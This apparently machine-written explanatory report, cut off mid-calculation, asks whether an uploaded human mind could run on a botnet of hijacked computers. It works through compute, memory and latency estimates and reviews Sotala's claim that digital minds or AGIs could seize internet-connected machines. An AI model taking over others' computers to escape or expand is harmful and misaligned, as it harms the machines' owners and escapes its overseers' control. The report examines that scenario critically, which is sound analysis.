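# Could an uploaded mind run on a network of hijacked computers?

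## What is the scenario of an upload on hijacked computers?

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a hypothetical technology for running a particular human mind as a computer program. Researchers would scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on a computer. If the model were accurate enough, it would behave much as the scanned person would have. The running program is called an emulation, or upload.

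Like any program, an upload would need hardware, and anyone with a copy of the file and suitable hardware could start another one. Some people therefore fear that an upload could leave the computers its makers gave it and run on a botnet, a network of devices that somebody controls without their owners' consent. Whether this could happen depends on what an emulation needs from its hardware and whether a botnet can provide it. No human emulation exists, so all figures for these needs are estimates, and they vary enormously with how much biological detail the program has to include.

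### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the standard definitions of emulation and simulation. An emulation reproduces a system's internal causal workings at a suitable level of detail, while a simulation reproduces its outward results.

They also give a mathematical version. A system has a state x(t), which changes under inputs I by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and it produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state X, rule F and output function G, simulates the first if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. In an emulation, the outputs match because both systems change state by the same rule, so a clever choice of G alone can't produce the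 match.

Taken strictly, this definition would probably rule out emulating a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, which means that a tiny initial error grows until the copy no longer behaves like the original. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard. Brains work despite being noisy, so a model whose errors stay below the brain's own noise would be practically indistinguishable from one way the original might have behaved. They also allow a difference in speed. An emulation that took a day to live through one minute would still count, which matters a good deal for a mind running on poor hardware.

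The hard part is knowing how much detail an emulation needs. A program that emulates an old computer copies the contents of its memory and what its processor does with them, but ignores the voltages in the wires. Nobody knows which details of a brain can be ignored in the same way. Copying each neuron and its connections may be enough, or the program may have to simulate individual molecules, which would take far more computing power. Sandberg and Bostrom also separate the claim that a computer could in principle compute what a brain computes from the stronger claim that doing so is feasible. The botnet scenario requires it to be feasible on other people's laptops.

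A language model trained on someone's writings differs from an upload, although it might fool that person's friends for a while. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a model trained on a diary, which can pick up the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would most likely invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Such a model might run on modest hardware, but that is no evidence about the hardware an upload would need.

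Zanichelli and colleagues count the diary model as a simulation because it matches only outputs. In brain research, "simulation" more often means a model of neural activity that need not reproduce any particular brain, and the word has that meaning in the rest of this report. All large brain models so far are simulations in this sense.

No human emulation exists in 2026, and the closest work is on very small animals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, whose survey runs to September 2025, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models built on the fly's wiring reproduced some known circuit behaviour. No one had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-spike precision. The largest human sample mapped connection by connection was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain, and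 people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Groups with large computing clusters had run simulations approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons and did not reproduce any person's wiring.

### The brain and the computer in plain terms

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals to other neurons with spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A synapse is a connection between two neurons. A neuron spikes when enough of the neurons that send it signals have just spiked. Some synapses have much more influence than others, and their strengths change with experience.

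An emulation has to keep track of the weightings of its synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex in which researchers found roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or more than 4,000 synapses per neuron. Most of an emulation's memory therefore goes on storing the state of its synapses.

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplying 3.7 by 2.4, that a machine can do each second. It is measured in FLOP/s. An emulation runs in real time if it simulates one second of brain activity per second of clock time. With too little computing power, it runs slower.

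Memory here means the fast working memory that a processor can reach immediately. Slower storage may hold much more, but a processor that had to fetch every item from it would run too slowly, like a cook who has to walk to the larder for each ingredient.

Latency is the time a message takes to travel from one machine to another, and bandwidth is the amount of data a link can move per second. A link can have high bandwidth and still be slow to respond. A lorry full of hard drives moves a vast amount of data in an afternoon, but the first byte arrives hours after someone asks for it. A phone call carries very little data, with almost no delay.

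How much latency matters depends on how often the parts of a task need to communicate. Teachers can mark thousands of exam scripts at home without speaking to each other until the end, because the work splits into independent pieces. Computer scientists call a computation tightly coupled when its parts must constantly exchange information. The brain looks much more like a tightly coupled computation, since what a neuron does next depends on spikes that have just arrived from thousands of others.

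Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from splitting a program across many processors. If a fraction f of the program can run in parallel, then n processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1−f) + f/n). With f at 95 percent, even a million processors give a speed-up of just under 20, because the remaining 5 percent still has to run step by step. A brain does most of its work in parallel, so its f may be very close to 1, and the law may not limit the speed-up much. But the formula leaves out the time spent sending messages between processors, which can exceed the time spent on arithmetic in a tightly coupled task.

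### Where the idea comes from

The idea that uploads would multiply is older than the idea that they would steal the hardware to do it. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 1994 that employers would copy willing uploads until wages fell to about the cost of running an upload, which assumes that people pay for the hardware.

*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the most explicit account of a digital mind stealing computing power. Sotala uses "digital mind" for both uploads and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is software that matches people across a wide range of tasks without copying a brain. He writes that a digital mind could buy more hardware or get it illegally, for example by hacking. He estimates that a mind needing 10^13 FLOP/s could run 12,000 copies of itself on hijacked computers. This assumes that it could take over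 no more machines than the most successful human operators of hijacked networks at the time, and that a personal computer has a hundred times the power it had in 2012.

Sotala doesn't show his calculation, but other figures in the same passage give the same result. He cites Folding@home, a volunteer computing project that runs on machines their owners lend over the internet. It reached around 10^15 FLOP/s with 290,000 active machines, or about 3.4 billion FLOP/s each. Multiplying that by 100 for better hardware and by 350,000 for the machines in the largest botnet in the studies he cites gives about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Dividing by the 10^13 FLOP/s each copy needs gives the 12,000 copies.

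Quoting that number for uploads would be a mistake. The figure of 10^13 FLOP/s is one of Sotala's estimates for minds that don't have to copy a brain. For an upload in real time, he gives Sandberg and Bostrom's likely range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s earlier in the paper. Even at the bottom of that range, his whole imagined botnet would supply only about an eighth of what one upload needs. Sotala calls his estimate "relatively conservative", which seems fair for the number of machines an intruder could control, although he also cites a study in which botnets rarely had more than a few thousand effective members. But the estimate isn't conservative about how much computing power an upload needs.

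The calculation also pools the machines, dividing 350,000 computers among 12,000 copies, or about 29 computers per copy. It doesn't account for memory or for the traffic between those 29 computers.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, raise the idea again in one sentence, which is about AGIs and doesn't mention uploads. They write that AGIs could "plausibly take control of Internet-connected machines" for the computing power. The sentence appears in a discussion of hardware overhang, where computers become cheap and plentiful before anyone has the software for a mind, so there is room to run many copies of the first such program. A footnote adds that an AGI with money could legally rent a large amount of computing for a short time.

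Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) say in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger from uploads depends partly on whether processor time is easy to steal.

According to the summary in the online study guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the section on emulation in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is about how to make an upload. This requires scanning a brain, turning the scans into a model, and having enough hardware to run it. The summary doesn't mention theft.

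Other writers emphasize copying and don't specify where the hardware would come from. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast and exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software, "provided computer hardware is available". Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* describes a single uploaded brain becoming a vast population of very fast thinkers, if uploads can be copied and run on hardware faster than the brain. A botnet is one proposed way to get the hardware without paying for it.

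Web forums have looser versions of the scenario, including some in which uploads escape to every electronic device within reach. Forum users arguing about AI on botnets have also raised the main objection, that splitting one computation over many machines soon brings diminishing returns because the machines spend more time waiting for each other than working.

### Three versions of the scenario

Much of the disagreement goes away once it is clear how the mind is supposed to sit on the machines.

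In the simplest version, every hijacked computer runs a complete emulation, so a botnet of ten thousand machines runs ten thousand minds. These can exchange messages as slowly as people do, and if an owner switches a machine off, only that copy stops. Comparisons with copying digital files suggest this version, and it would be the most alarming one if it worked. It requires a single home computer to store and run an emulation of an entire human brain.

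A second possibility is one emulation spread over many home computers, each holding part of the brain. No individual computer has to be very powerful, but every spike that passes from one part to another has to cross the internet. Sotala's estimate of 29 machines per copy fits this scenario, even though he writes about the copies as if they were self-contained.

The upload might instead take over a data centre, a building full of powerful processors with fast links between them. Researchers would run an emulation on similar hardware anyway, so the engineering objections are weaker. The main doubt is whether an upload could gain and keep control of a data centre, since it would have paying customers and staff who monitor the load.

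### The four tests

Any network that is to host an emulation has to pass four tests.

Most discussions consider only the computing power required. A network with too little computing power to run the mind in real time can still run it more slowly.

Memory is a stricter limit than processing speed, because a processor can't update synapses that don't fit in memory. A machine can also be fast enough for a simulation but have too little memory for it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one top-end processor of 2025 could do the arithmetic for a mouse brain of simple model neurons in real time, but that the simulation would need several times the memory that processor has. For simulations of mammal brains in general, they name memory and the links between processors as the main hardware bottlenecks, ahead of processing power.

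The communication test is whether spikes can travel between parts of the emulation soon enough (latency) and in sufficient numbers (bandwidth) for the brain's activity to unfold as it should. The test doesn't involve the internet when a whole emulation fits on one machine, but it may well decide whether the emulation can run when home computers share the work.

The last test is whether the emulation can keep running as machines drop out. Computers come and go as people shut their laptops, lose their connections and replace old machines, which engineers call churn. When a job consists of independent tasks, another computer can take over the work of one that leaves. But a computer that leaves a spread-out emulation takes the current state of its synapses with it, so the remaining machines have to wait for it to come back or return the whole mind to an earlier saved state.

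The same set of machines has to meet all four requirements at once, and easing one tends to tighten another. For example, spare copies of each slice protect against churn, but they take up memory and add traffic. Using fewer, larger machines reduces traffic but requires more capacity from each one, and home computers come in a limited range of sizes.

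## How much computing power and memory does an emulated human brain need?

Nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation has to include, so in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom made a separate estimate for each of several levels of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues later chose two models and estimated what each would need.

### The 2008 estimates

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail for emulating a brain. The most abstract levels treat the brain as a set of modules or regions. Their estimates of computing power begin at level 3, where the program tracks the average activity of groups of neurons. At level 4, it simulates individual neurons that spike. At level 5, it divides each neuron into compartments, which are short stretches of the cell with their own voltage, and calculates the currents in each one. Deeper levels add chemicals, then proteins, then single molecules.

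The table gives their figures for running a human brain in real time. A petabyte (PB) is a thousand terabytes, or a million gigabytes.

| Level | What the program tracks | Number of items | Steps per second | FLOP/s | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 connections | 100 | 10^15 | 0.05 PB |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10^15 connections | 1,000 | 10^18 | 8 PB |
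| 5 | Voltages and currents within neurons | 10^15 compartments | 10,000 | 10^22 | 10 PB |
| 6 | Concentrations of chemicals | 10^18 concentrations | 10,000 | 10^25 | 1,000 PB |
| 9 | States and locations of proteins | 10^21 states | 1 million | 10^30 | 1 million PB |
| 10 | Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 3.1 × 10^11 PB |

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated the computing power by multiplying the number of items by the operations per update and the steps per second. At level 4 they assume 10 operations per update, which should give 10^19 FLOP/s, so the 10^18 in their table looks like a mistake. They call the estimates "quite debatable", and a factor of ten is small compared with the differences between levels.

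People usually quote a range of 10^15 to 10^30 FLOP/s, which runs from level 3 to level 9. The range is so wide because going from level 3 to level 9 multiplies the number of items by 10^8, the operations per update by 1,000 and the steps per second by 10,000. Each figure is for a different program, so the range reflects uncertainty about which program would reproduce the person, rather than the margin of error around a single best guess.

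Sandberg and Bostrom assume that at some level the finer details stop mattering individually, which they call scale separation. For example, physicists can predict the behaviour of a laser beam without following every atom, but to predict the large swirls in a turbulent fluid they need to follow the small ones too. If brains were like turbulent fluids in this respect, none of the levels of detail that need less computing power would produce an emulation.

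Their best evidence on which level is enough was an informal poll of a small group at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. The consensus was levels 4 to 6, which gives the range of 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s that Sotala quotes. Two participants were more optimistic, and two thought an emulation might need elements from level 8 or 9, at least initially.

Sandberg and Bostrom also expect that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. The first uploads would then be the hardest to run on a botnet.

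Memory is less uncertain than computing power over part of this range. Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the computing power needed by 10,000 but increases the memory by only a quarter, largely because level 5 does more arithmetic on each item, more often, which takes no extra space. Level 6 needs a hundred times as much memory as level 5 because the program has to store a hundred chemical concentrations for each of 10^16 compartments.

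### Two reference models

Zanichelli and colleagues give estimates for a simple model and a moderately complex one, which between them bracket many current simulations.

In the simple model, each neuron is a point with one changing number, its voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower the voltage, which drifts back towards a resting value between them. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron spikes and the voltage resets. Simulating each neuron takes 4 to 40 operations per simulated millisecond, so the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would need at most about 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s to run in real time. Simulating the synapses, each of which produces a current that rises and fades after a spike, would take additional computation.

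The moderately complex model gives each neuron five compartments. Each compartment follows the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, which describe how sodium and potassium flow through channels in the cell membrane as the channels open and close. Five compartments are probably enough to capture some of the computation in dendrites, the branches where a neuron receives its signals. Each synapse in the model also has a stock of resources that spikes use up and that refills within seconds, so a recently active synapse may have less effect for a while.

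Neither model includes long-term changes in its synapses, so neither could form new memories. Sandberg and Bostrom write that an emulation without synaptic change would probably be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia" (the inability to form new long-term memories). An upload that had to keep itself running on hijacked machines for weeks would presumably need to remember what it had done on earlier days.

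Both models also omit glia, which are brain cells other than neurons, and neuromodulators such as dopamine, which change how large numbers of neurons respond. Zanichelli and colleagues stress that even the five-compartment model isn't an upper bound. A more realistic neuron might need hundreds of compartments.

### The arithmetic for the five-compartment model

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the internet forum LessWrong, estimates how many machines the five-compartment model would need. Its author wrote the main text with help from Claude, a language model, and says that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the detailed calculations. The author describes these calculations as rough, so they need checking, but most of the steps are simple enough to redo by hand.

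Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repository*, published the datasets behind the 2025 report, and the post cites these for the cost of updating each neuron and synapse. The model moves forward in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, or 10,000 steps per simulated second. A synapse costs 80,000 FLOP/s and a neuron costs 3.45 million. For a brain with 170 trillion synapses and 86 billion neurons, this gives:

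- synapses: 170 × 10^12 × 80,000 = 1.36 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- neurons: 86 × 10^9 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 0.03 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The total is about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and synapses account for 98 percent of it.

The computing estimates per synapse and per neuron look reasonable. At 80,000 FLOP/s, a synapse gets 8 operations per step, which is about right for updating three numbers. The figure for a neuron is equivalent to 690 operations per compartment per millisecond. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the Hodgkin-Huxley equations need between a few hundred and well over a thousand.

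The total is close to the 2008 figure for level 4, although the model has compartments and so belongs at level 5. The difference is that Sandberg and Bostrom assumed about 10,000 compartments per neuron at level 5, against five here. With 500 compartments, the neurons alone would need about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and the total would roughly triple. (Carlsmith's much lower estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s is for matching what the brain can do by any method, so it isn't an estimate for emulation.)

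Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that a machine like Colossus could emulate a human brain at this level. Colossus is a cluster that the company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100s, data-centre processors with 80 GB of fast memory each. They put the cluster's speed at over 10^20 FLOP/s, which seems to be well above what the emulation needs.

But that figure relies on special circuits for multiplying large, dense grids of numbers, and the post's author argues that a brain simulation can't use them because its connections are sparse and irregular. Without those circuits, an H100 manages about 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and the whole cluster provides only half the computing power the model needs. Storing numbers with less precision doubles the speed, so the cluster almost meets the requirement. The conclusion therefore only just holds, and only if every processor is busy all the time.

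### Holding the synapses in memory

The post allows 16 bytes for each synapse, enough for three changing quantities and a number that identifies the neuron at the other end, at four bytes each. For 170 trillion synapses, that comes to 2.7 petabytes. The neurons would add only about 7 terabytes, even at 80 bytes each, which allows four variables per compartment.

Other ways of estimating the memory give similar answers. The post's main text gives a figure of about 100 bits to specify each synapse, or 2.1 petabytes for the whole brain. Sandberg and Bostrom get 8 petabytes at level 4 by assuming six times as many synapses and half as many bytes for each. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of four, which is close for this subject, but all of them assume that a few numbers per synapse are enough.

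A computer with 32 GB of memory could hold about 1/85,000 of the 2.7 petabytes, so a hijacked home computer could not run a complete mind by itself unless someone found a way to make the emulation far smaller. But El Capitan, a supercomputer in the United States, has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough to hold two emulations.

### Moving the synapses in and out of memory

Storing 2.7 petabytes is much easier than reading all of it 10,000 times a second, which the processors have to do if the program updates every synapse at every step. That is 27 exabytes (27,000 petabytes) a second, not counting writing the new values back.

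An H100 can read about 3 terabytes a second from its memory, so reading all 80 GB takes 27 milliseconds, but each step must finish in 0.1 milliseconds to keep up with real time. The 34,000 H100s with just enough memory to hold the synapses would therefore run the brain about 270 times slower than real time. Reaching real time this way would take 9 million H100s, each storing few enough synapses to read them all in 0.1 milliseconds. The post's estimate of 400,000 to 1 million assumes that processors can reuse some of the data, and it is still higher than the 209,000 needed for the arithmetic alone.

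The processors would be idle for most of this time. Updating a synapse takes 8 operations, but an H100 could do about 350 in the time it needs to fetch those 16 bytes. Engineers call this problem the memory wall, and it has been getting worse for decades. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, peak processing speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory speed has grown only 1.6-fold.

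Memory capacity has also grown more slowly than processing power. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power of Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004, but only 540 times the memory.

This reverses the outlook of 2008, when Sandberg and Bostrom thought it feasible to store all the neurons and connections in a large computer's working memory, and saw real-time speed as the more serious problem. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, writes that the main computational bottleneck is now reading and writing the data quickly enough. He also thinks hardware is a smaller obstacle to emulation than the lack of data for setting the models' parameters.

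The hardware a simulation needs depends on the type of model as well as the number of neurons and synapses. According to *Computational characteristics and hardware implications of brain tissue simulations*, a thesis from the Swiss university EPFL, grouping simulations by these numbers hides fundamental differences between the models. One model might be limited by how fast the processors do arithmetic, while in another of the same size the processors wait for data from memory. The figures here apply to one model, and another could have a different bottleneck.

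### Updating synapses only when a spike arrives

Most of that memory traffic is unnecessary. The post assumes that an average neuron spikes about once a second. At 10,000 steps a second, a typical synapse processes a spike in about one of them, and in the other 9,999 its variables change predictably.

An event-driven simulation skips those steps. The program leaves the synapse alone until a spike reaches it, then calculates in one go what would have happened in the meantime. For example, let x be a synapse's stock of resources, with x = 1 when the stock is full. After a spike has used some of it up, the stock refills according to

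x(t + Δ) = 1 − (1 − x(t)) e^(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the time since the last update and τ sets how quickly the synapse recovers. If a spike leaves x at 0.6 and τ is 0.8 seconds, then one second later x is 1 − 0.4 × e^(−1.25), or about 0.89. One calculation has replaced 10,000 small steps, with no loss of accuracy.

Catching up like this takes about 100 operations per spike, mostly to compute exponentials. At one spike a second, each synapse needs 100 FLOP/s instead of 80,000, and all the synapses together need only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

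The Hodgkin-Huxley equations for the neurons have no such shortcut. The neurons' voltages change continuously, so the program still has to update them at every step, which takes 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The total falls to 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 44 times less than before. The post estimates a reduction of 10 to 50 times in practice, because tracking the spikes and delivering them to other processors takes extra work.

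The post and the 2025 report disagree about how much event-driven synapses save. Zanichelli and colleagues write that such synapses cut the total by "several orders of magnitude", even if the five-compartment neurons still update at every step. That is inconsistent with the costs the post takes from their data. Neurons make up 2 percent of the original total, so removing the synapses altogether would make it only about 47 times smaller. The post's smaller saving fits these costs better.

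Sandberg and Bostrom doubted that event-driven simulation would help at all. If N neurons have 10,000 synapses each and every neuron spikes once a second, an event-driven program has to handle 10,000 × N spike arrivals a second. A program that updates every neuron every 0.1 milliseconds also makes 10,000 × N updates a second, so they concluded that the two methods would be about equally fast.

But the step-by-step program in that comparison updates only the neurons at every step, and processes a synapse only when a spike crosses it. The five-compartment estimate starts from a less efficient program that updates every synapse at every step, which would mean 100 million × N updates a second in the same example. The large saving is real, but it comes from fixing an inefficiency that a good programmer might never have introduced, and it shouldn't be counted again for a program that already avoids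 it.

Event-driven simulation also reduces memory traffic. If a processor moves 64 bytes each time it reads, changes and writes back a synapse, one spike a second at each synapse means moving about 11 petabytes a second instead of 27 exabytes. But every synapse has to stay in memory between spikes, because a spike could arrive at any moment. The simulation therefore needs as much memory as before, and memory capacity becomes the limit.

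The table compares how many H100s the five-compartment model would need in real time for each purpose.

| What the H100s have to do | Every synapse at every step | Event-driven, one spike a second |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the synapses | 34,000 | 34,000 |
| Do the arithmetic | 209,000 | about 5,000 |
| Move the synapses in and out of memory | 9 million | 3,600 at full memory speed, 12,000 to 36,000 more realistically |

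The bottom right entry is a range because spikes arrive at scattered places in memory, and the post assumes that processors then reach only 10 to 30 percent of their full memory speed. The post concludes that memory traffic is no longer a problem, but the upper end of the range is slightly more than the number of H100s needed to hold the synapses. If the average neuron spiked three times a second, which the post treats as a cautious assumption, the range would be 36,000 to 109,000 H100s, and memory traffic would again be the limit.

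Those figures also leave out the neurons. Reading 80 bytes for each neuron at every step would add nearly 70 petabytes of memory traffic a second, unless the program advanced a small batch of neurons by several steps before fetching the next batch. Memory capacity is the main limit only if spikes are rare and the software is efficient.

### The estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s

The post's final estimate is that running one emulation in real time needs hardware equivalent to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, with a central figure of 20,000. At $2 an hour for each H100, this would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, which could be a motive for using hijacked computers.

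The estimate starts from the five-compartment model and adds long-term changes in the synapses, so that the emulation can form memories. The extra variables double the memory needed from 16 to 32 bytes per synapse, for a total of about 5 petabytes. Storing many of the numbers at half the precision reduces this to about 3.5 petabytes. Dividing by the 80 GB of memory on each H100 gives 44,000 H100s, rounded to 40,000 in the post's pessimistic case.

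To get below that, the program has to delete synapses. The central case assumes that removing the weakest ones cuts the memory to about 2 petabytes, and the optimistic case assumes 1 petabyte. There is some basis for this, since a minority of synapses have most of the influence, but according to the post, nobody has validated it for detailed brain simulations. It is also an odd assumption for an upload, which is meant to preserve a particular person. Deleting half of somebody's synapses might be harmless, or it might remove a good part of what they know.

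The required precision is also uncertain. Changes in a synapse can be tiny and add up over a long time, so the variables that record them may need full precision. The post mentions this possibility and estimates that it would require about 4.5 petabytes of memory, which would take 56,000 H100s. Without deleting synapses, the range should therefore be about 44,000 to 56,000 H100s, entirely above the published range. The pessimistic case is closer to a plain reading of the model than the central case is.

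Schons's estimate looks like confirmation. He calculates that a human brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need 20,000 GPUs (processors like the H100) and would still run slowly because the GPUs would spend most of their time moving data. He allows 1 to 100 kilobytes of memory for a simple neuron. If each GPU has 80 GB, his total works out at about 19 kilobytes per neuron, whereas the five-compartment model needs about 32 kilobytes for each neuron's synapses.

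The memory figures agree to within a factor of two, but the estimates aren't independent, because Schons was a lead author of the 2025 report and the post relies on that report. The two figures of 20,000 are also for different programs. Schons's neurons are far simpler, while the post uses more detailed neurons and gets the same number by deleting synapses.

Andregg, whose company is building optical computers, is more optimistic. He suggests that running a human brain may be easier than people assume if a model of the brain's circuits is enough. But he still regards connectivity as a significant challenge, and says estimates often overlook communication between parts of the brain.

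None of these figures covers the most detailed levels of emulation. If emulation needed level 6, Sandberg and Bostrom's figure of 1,000 petabytes would fill the memory of about 12.5 million H100s. All the estimates in the tens of thousands depend on synapses being simple enough to describe with a few numbers.

### Could ordinary servers do it?

The memory requirement is less unusual than a count of H100s suggests. An H100 has very fast memory but not much of it, so a program that needs a lot of memory needs many H100s. Ordinary servers can have far more memory each. An emulation that forms memories needs 3.5 petabytes, which 1,750 servers with 2 terabytes each could hold. That is a fairly modest number of machines, but their speed is the main obstacle.

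Suppose each server can read 500 GB a second from memory and do 10^13 FLOP/s, roughly what a good two-processor server of the mid-2020s can manage. It then takes 4 seconds to read through its 2 terabytes once. If the program updated every synapse at every step, the server would have to do this 10,000 times for each simulated second. The upload would therefore take 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, to live through one second.

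Event-driven simulation is much faster. Each server would hold about 97 billion synapses. At one spike a second per synapse and 64 bytes per spike, it would move 6.2 terabytes for each simulated second, which would take about 12 seconds at full speed. At the slower speeds the post assumes for scattered access, it would take between 40 seconds and 2 minutes.

The arithmetic adds less, about 18 seconds if the processors reach their full speed, not counting the extra arithmetic for long-term memory. Rereading the neurons' variables at every step would add about 80 seconds, although good software could avoid most of that.

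The upload would therefore run perhaps 40 to 200 times slower than a living person. A day of its life would take from about six weeks to more than half a year. This assumes that the 1,750 servers exchange spikes fast enough that none has to wait for another, and that no server fails during the run.

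## How quickly must the parts of an emulation exchange signals?

The earlier estimate was that 1,750 ordinary servers could run an upload 40 to 200 times slower than a living person if no server ever had to wait for another. In practice, servers would often wait for spikes from neurons on other machines. A message takes a few millionths of a second to cross a supercomputer and perhaps 50 milliseconds (ms) to cross the internet, which is about 10,000 times longer.

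### How machines share a simulation

NEST is a widely used open-source program for simulating networks of spiking neurons. *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021) describes how it divides the work. Each machine holds some of the neurons and all the synapses that lead into them, and repeats the same cycle. It first moves its neurons forward by a short stretch of simulated time and notes which ones spike. Then it sends those spikes to the machines that hold the target neurons and waits for spikes from other machines. When they arrive, it looks up which of its synapses each spike belongs to, delivers the spikes to its neurons, and can then begin the next cycle.

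The machines don't have to exchange spikes after every update, because a spike takes time to travel along the axon, the fibre that carries it away from the neuron, and to cross the synapse. In Pronold and colleagues' test network this delay is always 1.5 ms, so a spike on one machine can't affect another machine until 1.5 ms later. NEST usually updates neurons every 0.1 ms, so the machines can do 15 updates between exchanges. In a model with different delays, the shortest one sets the interval between exchanges, and spikes with longer delays wait in a buffer at the target neuron until they are due.

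Signal delays between real neurons depend mostly on distance. Pronold and colleagues give a range from under 0.1 ms to over 10 ms. In a companion paper, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) put the delay at a fraction of a millisecond for neurons a few micrometres apart and at several milliseconds for connections between brain regions.

### The speed limit

Suppose that machines A and B each hold part of a brain. A spike takes a simulated time d to get from a neuron on one machine to a neuron on the other, and a message takes a clock time L to travel between the machines. Let T_A(t) be the clock time at which A finishes simulating the brain up to moment t, and T_B(t) the same for B. B can't get past moment t + d without A's spikes from moment t, so

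T_B(t + d) ≥ T_A(t) + L

A then needs B's spikes in turn:

T_A(t + 2d) ≥ T_B(t + d) + L

Together these give T_A(t + 2d) ≥ T_A(t) + 2L. Simulating 2d of brain time takes at least 2L of real time, so the emulation can't run faster than d/L times real time, however fast the processors are.

With d = 1 ms and L = 50 ms, the emulation runs at least 50 times slower than a living brain, so one day of the upload's life takes at least seven weeks.

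The limit applies only when signals go both ways. If machine A sent spikes to machine B and never received any, A could run at full speed and B would follow 50 ms behind. With many machines, the limit is set by the loop of connections with the lowest ratio of total biological delay to total latency. The brain has many loops, because a region that sends signals to another usually gets signals back.

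The table gives the limit for three values of d. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) gives InfiniBand, a type of fast network common in supercomputers, a latency of 0.5 to 5 microseconds, depending on its age. The two minimum long-distance latencies follow from the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 km per millisecond. The 50 ms figure is an assumption for two homes far apart.

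| Link between machines | One-way latency | d = 0.1 ms | d = 1 ms | d = 10 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older InfiniBand, same building | 0.005 ms | 20 times faster than real time | 200 times faster | 2,000 times faster |
| 200 km of fibre, at the speed of light | 1 ms | 10 times slower | real time | 10 times faster |
| Internet, two distant homes | 50 ms | 500 times slower | 50 times slower | 5 times slower |
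| Opposite sides of the world, at the speed of light | 100 ms | 1,000 times slower | 100 times slower | 10 times slower |

Better equipment cannot reduce the delay below the minimum set by the speed of light. London and New York are about 5,600 km apart, so a message through fibre takes at least 28 ms. For an emulation with d = 1 ms to run in real time, any two machines that share such a connection would have to be within 200 km of each other, even if the cables were perfectly straight. Routers and home equipment add several milliseconds, which is often longer than the signal's travel time between nearby machines.

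The average latency is also too low a value for L. When every machine waits for all the others, the emulation can run only as fast as the slowest one. Ammendola, Biagioni and colleagues (2018), in *The brain on low power architectures*, timed a simulation of 2.9 million neurons on a research cluster. The simulation spent less than 1 percent of its time sending spikes and 36 percent waiting for every part of the program to reach the same point. Home computers would presumably wait longer, because they differ in age and people would be playing games on some of them.

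### Can the emulation avoid waiting?

The emulation could run in real time if it let spikes arrive late, so that a delay of 1 ms became 50 ms, but this would make it a different brain. According to Pronold and colleagues, people need about 270 ms to decide whether a picture contains a living thing. At 50 ms a trip, a signal could cross between machines only five times in that time.

Each machine could also predict the spikes it is waiting for, carry on, and go back if the prediction was wrong. Programmers use this method in simulations where messages are rare, but in an emulation they would be frequent. A neuron with 2,000 synapses that each get one spike a second receives about 100 spikes in 50 ms. Even if 90 of these came from the same machine, the program would have to predict which synapses the other ten arrived at and when.

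Choosing which neurons go on which machine helps more. If only connections with delays of at least 10 ms crossed the internet, the emulation could run at a fifth of real time with 50 ms latency. But each machine would have to hold a whole brain region, and home computers have far too little memory for that. Senk and colleagues describe a model of a square millimetre of cortex, the brain's outer layer, with roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. At 16 bytes per synapse, this takes 16 GB. A home computer with 8 GB free could hold half a square millimetre, and the adjacent tissue would be on another computer. Neurons on either side of that border can be a few micrometres apart, with delays well under a millisecond, so d = 1 ms is a generous assumption for home computers.

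### How much would a home computer have to send?

Latency is only half of the communication test. The home connection also has to carry all the spikes.

With 8 GB free on each machine, the 2.7 petabytes of synapses in the five-compartment model need about 340,000 machines. Each one holds roughly 250,000 neurons and 500 million synapses. Suppose first that the connections ignore the borders between machines, so that nearly all of a neuron's 2,000 outgoing synapses are on other computers. At one spike a second per neuron, each machine sends

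250,000 × 2,000 = 500 million messages a second.

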